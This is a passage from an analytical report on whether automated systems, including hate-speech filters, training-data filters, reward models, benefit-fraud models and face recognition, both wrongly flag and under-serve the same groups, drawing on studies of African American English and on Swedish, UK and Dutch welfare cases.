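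This would also be a single error counted twice, as when a fraud flag automatically stops a payment. To find a second failure, an auditor would have to compare the answers each group gets from the stronger model when no safeguard has intervened.

To tell whether routing affects some groups more than others, researchers need the safeguard's false-flag rate for each language and dialect. None of the experiments above had these figures from a developer, and without them there is no basis for saying that any group loses more than another. If a product disclosed which model had answered, outsiders could estimate the rates by sending matched harmless requests in two dialects and counting how often the weaker model replied.

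## Studies of labels, training data and reward models

Mislabeled messages could lead both to a moderation model that over-flags AAE and to an assistant that answers it badly. In the proposed explanation, annotators who don't know the dialect mark harmless messages as offensive, and developers train filters on those labels. The filters then remove much of the dialect from the text that language models learn from, so the models serve its speakers worse. Better labels would reduce both failures if every step in this explanation is correct, but if one is wrong, the assistant could still answer AAE badly after a developer fixes the labels.

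### What annotators call offensive

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech detectors. It estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a 2016 classifier built from 60 million tweets and census data on race. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, of about 100,000, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

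A detector trained on the smaller collection repeated the pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the paper's term for English typical of white users. Judged by the annotators' labels, it missed toxic tweets less often in AAE (1.1 percent, against 7.9 percent in white-aligned English), so it did not do worse on AAE in both respects. Its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3 against 87.5 percent), which is possible only because annotators had labelled so few AAE tweets harmless.

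The pattern extends beyond these two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five.

These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The smaller collection's creators started their search from about 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech, which probably brought in many AAE tweets containing reclaimed slurs. This search method might explain part of the link between AAE and offensiveness in that collection.

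Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The first group said that 42.5 percent of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1 percent for the second group and 30.1 percent for the third. Only the instruction about race significantly changed whether the workers were offended themselves.

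So at least some of the "offensive" labels on AAE depend on what annotators know about the writer. The experiment doesn't show which labels are right. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some annotators may have softened their ratings to avoid looking prejudiced. The researchers didn't train a new detector on the revised labels, so the study doesn't show how many false flags better instructions would prevent.

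### Prejudice as a source of both errors

Prejudice could explain both false flags and annotators' failure to flag abuse aimed at Black people, whereas unfamiliarity with a dialect can explain only the false flags. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' racist beliefs with a questionnaire about racial inequality and resentment of minorities, then compared the scores with the annotators' ratings of posts.

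In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them anti-Black and five in AAE. Annotators with higher racist-belief scores rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 percent for the AAE posts. Racist beliefs had no significant relationship with how *offensive* annotators found the AAE posts.

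The second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, had similar results. The link between racist beliefs and finding AAE offensive just missed statistical significance, and political conservatism was a slightly better predictor of those ratings. In the first study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so recruiting more Black annotators might not be enough to correct the labels.

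This is the most direct evidence that one group of annotators can introduce both errors, but it is strong only for missed abuse. It is also correlational, because researchers cannot randomly assign racist beliefs. In a pilot comparison on anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17), but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

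### What filters remove

Language models first learn from large collections of text, mostly web pages, which developers filter before use. C4 is one of the best-known collections. Its creators deleted every page containing a word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates that this removed 42 percent of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English.

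No annotators' labels went into the blocklist behind the 42 percent figure, so the figure is not the middle of the chain, and explaining AAE to annotators would not have changed it. Other developers do use filters trained on labels. The Dolma corpus, for example, comes with a toxicity classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw collected.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured the share of AAE documents in 12 open training corpora. It was 0.007 percent in RedPajama and 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages used as a baseline, it was only 0.0009 percent. C4 had 0.07 percent with its blocklist and 0.11 percent without it. The blocklist removed more than a third of the AAE documents, but they were rare even without it.

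They also ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on web documents. Thirteen gave AAE documents lower average scores than mainstream ones and so were more likely to remove them. They compared average scores and did not apply the thresholds developers choose, so we don't know how much AAE each filter would delete in practice.

Eleven of the 16 filters were also more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversations than AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics. Since few such transcripts are online, Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect how much AAE ends up in the data more than the filters do.

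All these estimates depend on the 2016 dialect classifier, which does badly on web pages. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts the classifier rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be AAE, but in only 23 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne.

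The true share of AAE could therefore be even smaller than the published figures, unless the classifier also misses a lot of it. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between dialects, because a filter that correctly deletes a page of search terms may be counted as deleting AAE. The blocklist's 42 percent figure has the same weakness. Using the classifier on the labelled tweets is safer, because its creators built it for Twitter.

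Even the AAE in C4 may be poor training material. The judges thought that non-native speakers or machines had probably produced 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAE features. Some of the texts were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect. A model could learn a caricature of AAE from these texts, and simply collecting more web pages wouldn't correct it.

### Removal from training and flags in use

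In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the methods those reports describe for filtering training data. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups less well represented in the data.

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran web sentences through four training-data filters and three guard models to see whether the same sentences would trigger both. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary matched 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 and 43.6 percent, respectively. Filters could thus remove writing about transgender people from training data, and guard models could flag similar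 writing when someone sends it to an assistant.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary web text.

The filters also let through 2,948 sentences that one guard model classed as toxic or demeaning. These may not all be harmful, since people disagreed with most of the guard models' flags in the sample. The study shows a plausible shared cause of repeated over-flagging, but it examined mentions of a group rather than the group's dialect. The researchers also didn't train any models to test whether anyone got worse answers.

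### Reward models

People's judgments also affect a later stage of training. Developers often adjust an assistant to produce answers that score well with a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate human preferences. If the reward model gives AAE low scores, this adjustment could make the assistant worse for AAE speakers, even if no filter removed their dialect from the training data.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE). The reward models picked the better answer less often in the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 also scored mainstream English answers higher than AAE answers.

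Mire and colleagues give examples of both kinds of failure. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave a higher score to a refusal in mainstream English but to an answer revealing a PIN in AAE. When someone asked where to have a sick dog euthanised, another gave a higher score to a supportive answer in mainstream English but to a refusal in AAE. However, the two examples come from different reward models, and Mire and colleagues don't count how often each kind of mistake occurred.

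The general preference for mainstream English is less certain. When people had written both versions of a text, nine reward models significantly favoured AAE and six favoured mainstream English. Many of these preferences were small, and the texts had no prompts, so the test was unlike normal use. But the result raises the possibility that the reward models were partly reacting to the conversion software.

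*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found a mixed pattern in how reward models score AAE. When scoring single words, the models gave higher scores to words found only in AAE than to words found only in standard English. In full reasoning problems, they penalised AAE by an amount that depended on the task and the model. Both studies tested existing reward models, but neither trained an assistant against one to see whether the assistant's answers got worse.

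### Models with and without filtering

The strongest test of the chain is to change the filtering and see how the model changes. An early experiment by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) came close to this. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, they applied four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an early language model. Before detoxification, the model's *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on their white-aligned equivalents. At a very strong setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high.

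Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 white-aligned prompts. Detoxification lowered quality more for AAE, especially how well the text kept to the topic. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the toxicity labels the methods relied on, because annotators misjudge AAE and toxic comments often mention minorities. They measured the harm from detoxification but only inferred its cause, since they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Three of the four methods changed how the model generated text without changing its training, so those three didn't test the effect of training on less AAE.

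In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, after removing documents that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest filter left 22 percent of the documents. Filtering increased the models' *loss*, a measure of prediction error, on both AAE and white-aligned English, but more on AAE.

The model without the extra filter was already much worse on AAE, with a loss of 5.53 per token against 4.77, which means its perplexity on AAE was about twice as high. Welbl and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of AAE in C4. But C4's blocklist had already removed some AAE text, so this model was also trained on filtered data.

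Filtering may also have protected AAE speakers better. People rated continuations of AAE prompts at an average toxicity of 0.11 before the strictest filtering and 0.02 after it, compared with 0.10 and 0.04 for white-aligned prompts. With only 100 samples for each model and dialect, the difference between dialects is well within the margin of error. Still, a study that measured only prediction error would miss the benefit of fewer toxic replies.

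Other experiments measured more useful tasks but didn't report results by dialect. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61 percent of the text, lowered question-answering performance by an average of 2.7 percent. Heavy toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic language. A filter for text quality improved both abilities, even though it also removed data.

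Part of the loss from toxicity filtering could come from having less text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) kept the amount of training text constant and varied the share from 4chan, a message board known for abusive posts. Scores on a general knowledge exam changed little, from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent with 20 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent on this four-choice exam, so these small models had little ability to lose.

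| Experiment | What changed | Recognising toxic text | Quality of output | Results by dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Detoxification of a trained model | No test | Perplexity and human comparisons | Yes |
| Welbl and colleagues | Toxicity filter on training data | One overall score | Loss and human ratings | Loss and toxicity of output only |
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxicity and quality filters | Several tests | Question answering | No |
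| *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* | Share of 4chan text | One test | General benchmarks | No |

None of these experiments measured both false flags and answer quality for AAE speakers. The gap has been known since at least 2022, when *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* examined the assumptions about good English in a widely used quality filter but left the effects on models' behaviour to future work.

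### Scarce data, tokenisation and prompt wording

The main rival explanation is that the web pages developers collect contained little AAE to begin with, because people speak it far more than they publish it there. Scarcity could also cause both failures even if no annotators were prejudiced, since a detector trained on few examples of a dialect will judge it less reliably, and an assistant trained on few examples will understand it less well.

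Scarcity explains the results on labelled tweets less well. It should generally increase both false flags and misses, but the detector trained on the smaller collection made more false flags and fewer misses on AAE. That pattern seems more likely to come from biased labels or a biased choice of tweets. It's quite possible that labels cause most of the over-flagging while scarcity causes most of the poor answers.

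Yang offers some evidence for why scarcity would matter so much. A model learns by adjusting its parameters after each document. Yang found that AAE and standard English versions of the same problem would cause less similar adjustments than two unrelated documents in standard English. If this holds throughout training, a model that learns something from standard English may not learn to handle the same content in AAE.

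Another possible cause is *tokenisation*, the step that splits text into the pieces a model processes. It tends to split AAE into slightly more pieces per word. Yang removed that difference by making nine models read text one character at a time. The accuracy gap between dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so tokenisation at the time of use doesn't seem to be the main cause. The test can't rule out harm from tokenisation during training, because the models had still learned from normally tokenised text.

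The test prompts could also create part of the gap, if models react to any unusual spelling or if rewriting a sentence in another dialect changes its meaning. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the first possibility on safety filters for image generators. Dialect changed the filters' error rates substantially, while typing errors that altered the prompts by a similar amount barely changed them. Yang tested the second by using a separate model to score how similar paired texts were in meaning. Software-made dialect versions scored above 0.98 out of 1 against their originals, and real AAE tweets scored 0.92 against their standard English rewrites. These scores make a large change in meaning unlikely, but a small change can still turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

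Researchers could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical models on four versions of a corpus: unfiltered, filtered using ordinary toxicity labels, filtered using labels from annotators who knew the dialect, and unfiltered with much more genuine AAE added. They would then measure false flags, missed abuse and correct answers for AAE in each model. If better labels improved both moderation and answers, that would strongly support the chain. If only the added AAE improved the answers, scarcity would be the better explanation. The test is feasible at a small scale, since Welbl and colleagues trained each of their models in about five days on 128 processor cores.

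## Records from benefit agencies and identity checks

When a benefit agency investigates a claim, it usually finds out whether the claimant was entitled to the money. Its records can therefore show how often a system wrongly accused people in real use, and what happened to them. Four cases have records good enough to compare: Sweden's scoring of parental benefit claims, the UK welfare department's model for advance payments, the UK tax authority's suspension of Child Benefit, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

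The UK tax authority used an automated rule, which flags everyone who meets a written condition, such as spending 12 weeks abroad. The other three agencies used learned models, which are based on patterns in past cases, although Dutch officials also selected people to investigate by hand. Since a missed fraud benefits the claimant, evidence of under-service must come from payments that arrive late, stop wrongly or are hard to restart.

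### Parental benefit in Sweden

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays parents who take time off work to look after a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to score their applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to investigators who look for deliberate fraud. The agency refused to release data about the model, but its supervisory authority gave a set of results from 2017 to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

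Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases make these data unusually useful because they show how often people make mistakes, whether or not the model flags them. Multiplying the rate of mistakes among randomly chosen women by the number of women who applied estimates how many women made mistakes. Subtracting the number of those women the model flagged gives the number it missed.

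The table shows how many times as high each figure was for the first group as for the second.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False-positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

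The model more often missed cases in the opposite groups: men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. This is a trade-off between two kinds of error rather than a double failure for one group, but the groups that the model wrongly suspected more often also benefited less often from its misses.

Different rates of mistakes might explain part of the pattern, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argued about error rates in general. They don't easily explain the gap between women and men, because the random sample didn't show a higher rate of mistakes among women. But the sample included only about 590 women and 460 men, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Lighthouse Reports found that the other three groups were over-represented among the people the model selected, even relative to their share of real mistakes.

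The model also caught few mistakes. In a random sample that the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2 percent of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day. If the rate was similar among the 977,730 applicants of 2017, about 197,000 of them had a mistake. Even if all 5,082 people selected had been among them, the model would have missed 97 percent. The differences between groups in missed mistakes are therefore small compared with the number of mistakes that nobody looked for.

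After its supervisor criticised the model, the agency designed its own fairness test. Officials compare a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. The group fails if the first share is at least double the second, at most half of it, or more than 30 percentage points away from it. Officials run a second check only on groups that fail. They compare the group's share of all selections with its share of correct selections, and allow a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

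Men made up 44 percent of the random sample, so their share of investigations could fall to just over 22 percent without failing the test, leaving about 3.5 times as many women as men under investigation. When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test, only graduates failed the first comparison, because their share had halved, and they passed the second. So the agency could have kept using a model that wrongly flagged people without degrees more than three times as often as graduates. Neither comparison uses false-positive rates, misses or delays.

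There is much less evidence on delays. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes parents who couldn't afford essentials and says payments are delayed during an investigation, but it gives no figures on delays by group. Anders Viseth, who oversees the algorithm, denied that being investigated is a disadvantage, on the grounds that a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is a fair answer to the charge that software refuses claims, but it doesn't help a parent whose rent is due before the investigator decides. The agency also argued that its models find more errors than random checks would.

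The agency withdrew the model in the summer of 2025, shortly after the Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry. According to IMY's decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case that November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

### Advance payments in the UK

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to select requests for checking. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past advances. An official reviews each request the model rates as high risk and decides whether to pay.

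DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that the official refused the advance. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group (comparison group) | Chance of referral | Share of referrals that were correct |
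|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP doesn't give false-positive rates, but the two columns set a lower bound on how much they differ between groups. The model referred 55- to 65-year-olds 2.80 times as often as the comparison group, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct, so wrong referrals must have been more than 2.80 times as common per request. By the same reasoning, non-UK nationals faced wrong referrals at least 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. DWP accepted that the results for some age groups and for non-UK nationals called for action, and said it would retrain the model.

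The assessment calls the result for couples "good" because both figures move in the same direction. This could easily be wrong. If officials found that 30 percent of referrals of single claimants were correct, 700 of every 1,000 would be wrong. The same number of requests from couples would produce 830 referrals, of which only 7 percent would be correct, leaving about 770 wrong. Couples would then face more wrong referrals than single people despite the "good" result. This happens whenever more than about 21 percent of referrals of single claimants are correct, and the assessment doesn't give that figure.

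DWP is better placed than most agencies to measure misses. It sends officials a random selection of low-risk requests mixed with high-risk ones, without telling them which are which. From this it calculates that high-risk requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the random sample. If the sample is representative of all requests, the share of fraud that the model catches is

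true-positive rate = 2.9 × share of requests flagged.

A model that flagged 5 percent of requests would catch 14.5 percent of the fraud and miss the rest. DWP could calculate this for each group, but its assessment doesn't report missed fraud by group. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told Parliament that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. He added in his letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused.

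The harm to legitimate claimants appears small. When an official approved a high-risk request, the median delay was one day, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had flagged. DWP also points out that refusing an advance doesn't end someone's claim or stop them from asking again. These are reasonable defences, but a few people may have waited much longer than the median, and the assessment doesn't give delays by age or nationality. The flag also causes the delay, so the delay would not count as a separate failure.

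Elsewhere in the benefits system, a different group appears to be under-served. DWP estimates that claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). About a tenth of people on Personal Independence Payment and a fifth of those on Disability Living Allowance, both disability benefits, received too little. DWP attributes these shortfalls to claimants who didn't report that their condition had worsened or that they needed more help.

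But the advances model referred people who reported an illness only 37% as often as others. On these figures, the people most likely to be underpaid are not the people this model refers most often. The comparison is loose because the benefits differ and an illness is not always a disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, also found significant disparities by disability. In Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the campaigners who obtained that analysis describe disabled people as victims of discrimination by the system.

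The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, decided in August 2026 to take no further action. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted assurances, partly based on classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but a model can still refer foreign nationals more often if they are more likely to have other characteristics that raise the score. DWP's own figure of 2.27 shows that the model did refer them more often.

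### Child Benefit and travel records

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began checking whether parents who received Child Benefit had moved abroad. The Home Office matched claimants' details with airline passenger records and picked out anyone who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC stopped a claimant's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked for proof of residence.

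By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC later accepted that 59 percent of them were eligible and judged 38 percent ineligible, with the rest still undecided in April 2026. The true share of wrong suspensions could be lower than 59 percent, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have cleared some who had left the country. It could also be higher, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

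The 59 percent is a share of flags, and the false-positive rate was far lower. A 2024 pilot gives an idea of the difference because HMRC began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It suspended payments to 3,656 and found that 1,411 of those were eligible. About 39 percent of the suspensions were wrong, but these mistakes affected only about 0.7 percent of the eligible people in the sample. HMRC had expected its full programme to wrongly include less than 1 percent of Child Benefit recipients, and described the effect on them as a small administrative burden.

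Three changes after the pilot made mistakes more likely or harder to correct. HMRC dropped an early check for continuing UK employment because it had only temporary staff available and thought the check too difficult for them. The travel records covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had started. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page form with 73 questions, while travellers to other places received a six-page letter.

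Residents of Northern Ireland were particularly at risk of being wrongly flagged, because many fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the records showed them leaving the UK but not returning. The National Audit Office concludes that eligible people there were more likely to be flagged, but gives no false-positive rate. About 800 of the people under enquiry (3.4 percent) lived in Northern Ireland, only slightly more than its share of the UK's population. The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the difference can't be worked out from the published numbers.

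The long form is the best evidence in this case for a second failure. Wrong flags led directly to suspended payments, but HMRC made a separate decision to use the longer form, which made it harder for some wrongly flagged people than for others to get their money back. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes an Italian-born mother in Belfast who lost her payments after flying to Italy. She lived where false flags were more likely, and HMRC used the longer form for travel to Italy.

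HMRC couldn't say how many people received that form, though it believes they were the majority. It also couldn't calculate how long anyone waited for payments to resume, so we don't know whether EEA travellers waited longer. Among all the claims HMRC accepted as eligible, it had completed 76 percent of its enquiries by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. As of April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

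HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend and end payments. It estimated that the 23,794 enquiries would save £60 million. When it restarted the programme in March 2026, it restored the employment check, added ferry and rail records, excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and gave people a month to reply before suspending anything. It opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first, and later 100.

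### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did far more damage. For years the tax authority's benefits division wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and demanded large repayments, sometimes over small paperwork errors. It selected cases both with a machine-learning risk model and through investigations that officials opened into groups of parents, so the software was only part of the problem.

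The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined whether the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority selected people of foreign origin for checks more often than others, and whether they more often faced further action. Its 2022 report, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, because the division's practices had affected these people considerably more often. When a parent complains of discrimination, the tax authority must now prove that it treated that parent lawfully. The tax publisher Nextens reported that the parents had been eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud.

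That figure describes suspicion and is not a false-positive rate. But the institute's approach is well suited to finding a double failure, because selecting a parent for a check and deciding what to do next are separate decisions. If, among wrongly selected parents, the division stopped benefits more often for those of foreign origin, that would be a second failure. The institute's presumption of discrimination covers the practices as a whole, so it doesn't by itself establish that this happened to parents who had done nothing wrong.

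Individual parents suffered both a false accusation and the loss of money, although the loss usually followed from the accusation. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for redress. Each parent they recognised as a victim had received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. A letter to parliament, Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), responds to press reports that the redress scheme may have overcompensated some people.

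In 2020 a court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a different Dutch system, because it breached the right to privacy. A court can find such a breach without counting false flags by group, so the ruling does not show that fraud algorithms discriminate, though it is sometimes cited as proof. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) calls the judgment important but points out that it is limited to the circumstances of that case and reveals little about automated fraud detection in general.

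| Case | How the system flagged | False flags by group | Delayed or withheld service by group | Both failures for the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, parental benefit | Learned model | False-positive rate 1.7 times as high for women and 2.4 times for people with a foreign background | Not measured | Not measured |
| UK, Universal Credit advances | Learned model | Wrong referrals at least 2.3 times as common for non-UK nationals and 2.8 times for ages 55–65 | Not measured | Not measured |
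| UK, Child Benefit | Automated rule | More likely in Northern Ireland, but rate not measured | Longer form for EEA travellers, but delays not measured | Not measured |
| Netherlands, childcare benefit | Learned model and officials' own choices | People of foreign origin affected considerably more often | Part of the same finding | Yes for wrongly accused parents, but mostly one error with two effects |

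### The people nobody investigates

Agencies know little about the claims their systems pass, because they rarely check them. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 of 100,000 claims and finds fraud in 300 of them. It knows that 700 flags were wrong, but not whether the other 99,000 claims include 100 fraudulent ones or 5,000, so its system could be missing anywhere from 25 to 94 percent of fraudulent claims.

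The gap can also distort the next model. If investigators have mostly checked foreign nationals, they will have found most of their fraud among them, and a model trained on those results may send investigators back to the same people. DWP's random selection of low-risk requests offers some protection against this, if the department also trains its model on those cases. Försäkringskassan refused to say whether it had trained its models on random samples.

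The Swedish agency's newer plans have the same omission. Since October 2025 it has used an automated rule to choose which recipients of sickness benefit to check against tax records, to find people who were working while on sick pay. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) lists for the government the measures it plans to use to evaluate this control, including the number of reviewed cases with and without a wrong payment and the money recovered or saved. All the listed measures concern cases that the system selected, and none compares groups.

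Random checks are the obvious remedy, but they burden many honest claimants. If 1 percent of unflagged claims are fraudulent, an agency must check about 10,000 of them to find 100 frauds, and 9,900 honest people have to prove their entitlement. Comparing several groups requires even more checks. An agency can reduce the burden by continuing to pay people during the check, as HMRC now does while it waits for a claimant's first reply. DWP already examines random samples of claims to estimate fraud and underpayment across its main benefits, so it could use the same samples to look for both over-flagging and under-serving if it recorded enough about the claimants.

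Recording enough information is itself difficult. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could assess, because too few of the claimants its model referred had answered optional questions about ethnicity, disability and similar characteristics. The Swedish data came in five separate tables that nobody could link, so Lighthouse Reports could compare women with men and immigrants with others, but not immigrant women with other groups. In HMRC's case, the destinations were in a format that staff couldn't easily extract.

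Without such data, critics can only argue from how a system works. Amnesty International warns that Really Single, a Danish algorithm that looks for people who falsely claim to live alone, puts disabled people at risk if they live apart from their spouses because of a disability. The algorithm could plausibly flag these people wrongly, but only data on outcomes by group could show how often that happens.

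### Face recognition

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and treats them as showing the same person if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect when police search a database of faces, while a false rejection can lock someone out of a benefits website that compares a selfie with a passport.

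The US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The report is old for this field, and newer algorithms make fewer errors, but it remains useful because it gives both false-match and false-rejection rates by group. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false-rejection rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

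In American police photographs, false matches were most common for Native Americans, and more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. False rejections were more common for Asian people and Native Americans, and least common for Black people. Native Americans and Asian people therefore came closest to facing more of both errors, while Black people faced more false matches but fewer false rejections. These are patterns across many algorithms, and the order of the groups varied, so a buyer would need both error rates for the particular product. For example, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces.

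For Black people, the result also depended on the photographs. In lower-quality pictures taken at border crossings, false rejections were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST measured false matches in better pictures from immigration applications, and found them especially common among people from West and East Africa. Neither set of photographs by itself shows both errors affecting the same group. A person could still experience both if police falsely match them in a search of good photographs and a website falsely rejects them because of a poor webcam.

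Recent official tests of facial recognition in the UK concern police searches, where a miss usually benefits the person the police are looking for. These tests can therefore provide evidence of over-flagging but not of people being locked out of services. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested software used by police in London and South Wales. It found no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds.

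The laboratory's later test of software for searching the Police National Database, published in December 2025, found much larger gaps. At one setting, searches produced a false match for 0.04 percent of white people, 4.0 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. The figure for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9 percent) and men (0.4 percent). The Home Office responded that it had bought a replacement algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

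## Platform audits and users' own reports

A platform seldom finds out whether it was right to remove a post unless the author appeals, and it learns even less about threats that nobody reports. Outsiders therefore rely on audits that companies agree to, samples of posts that researchers collect, and users' own accounts. One audit looked for both wrongful removals and missed threats in Arabic and Hebrew posts on Meta's platforms during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021.

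### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network, to carry it out. BSR (2022) interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, read individual cases, and analysed internal data on content in both languages from Israel and Palestine.

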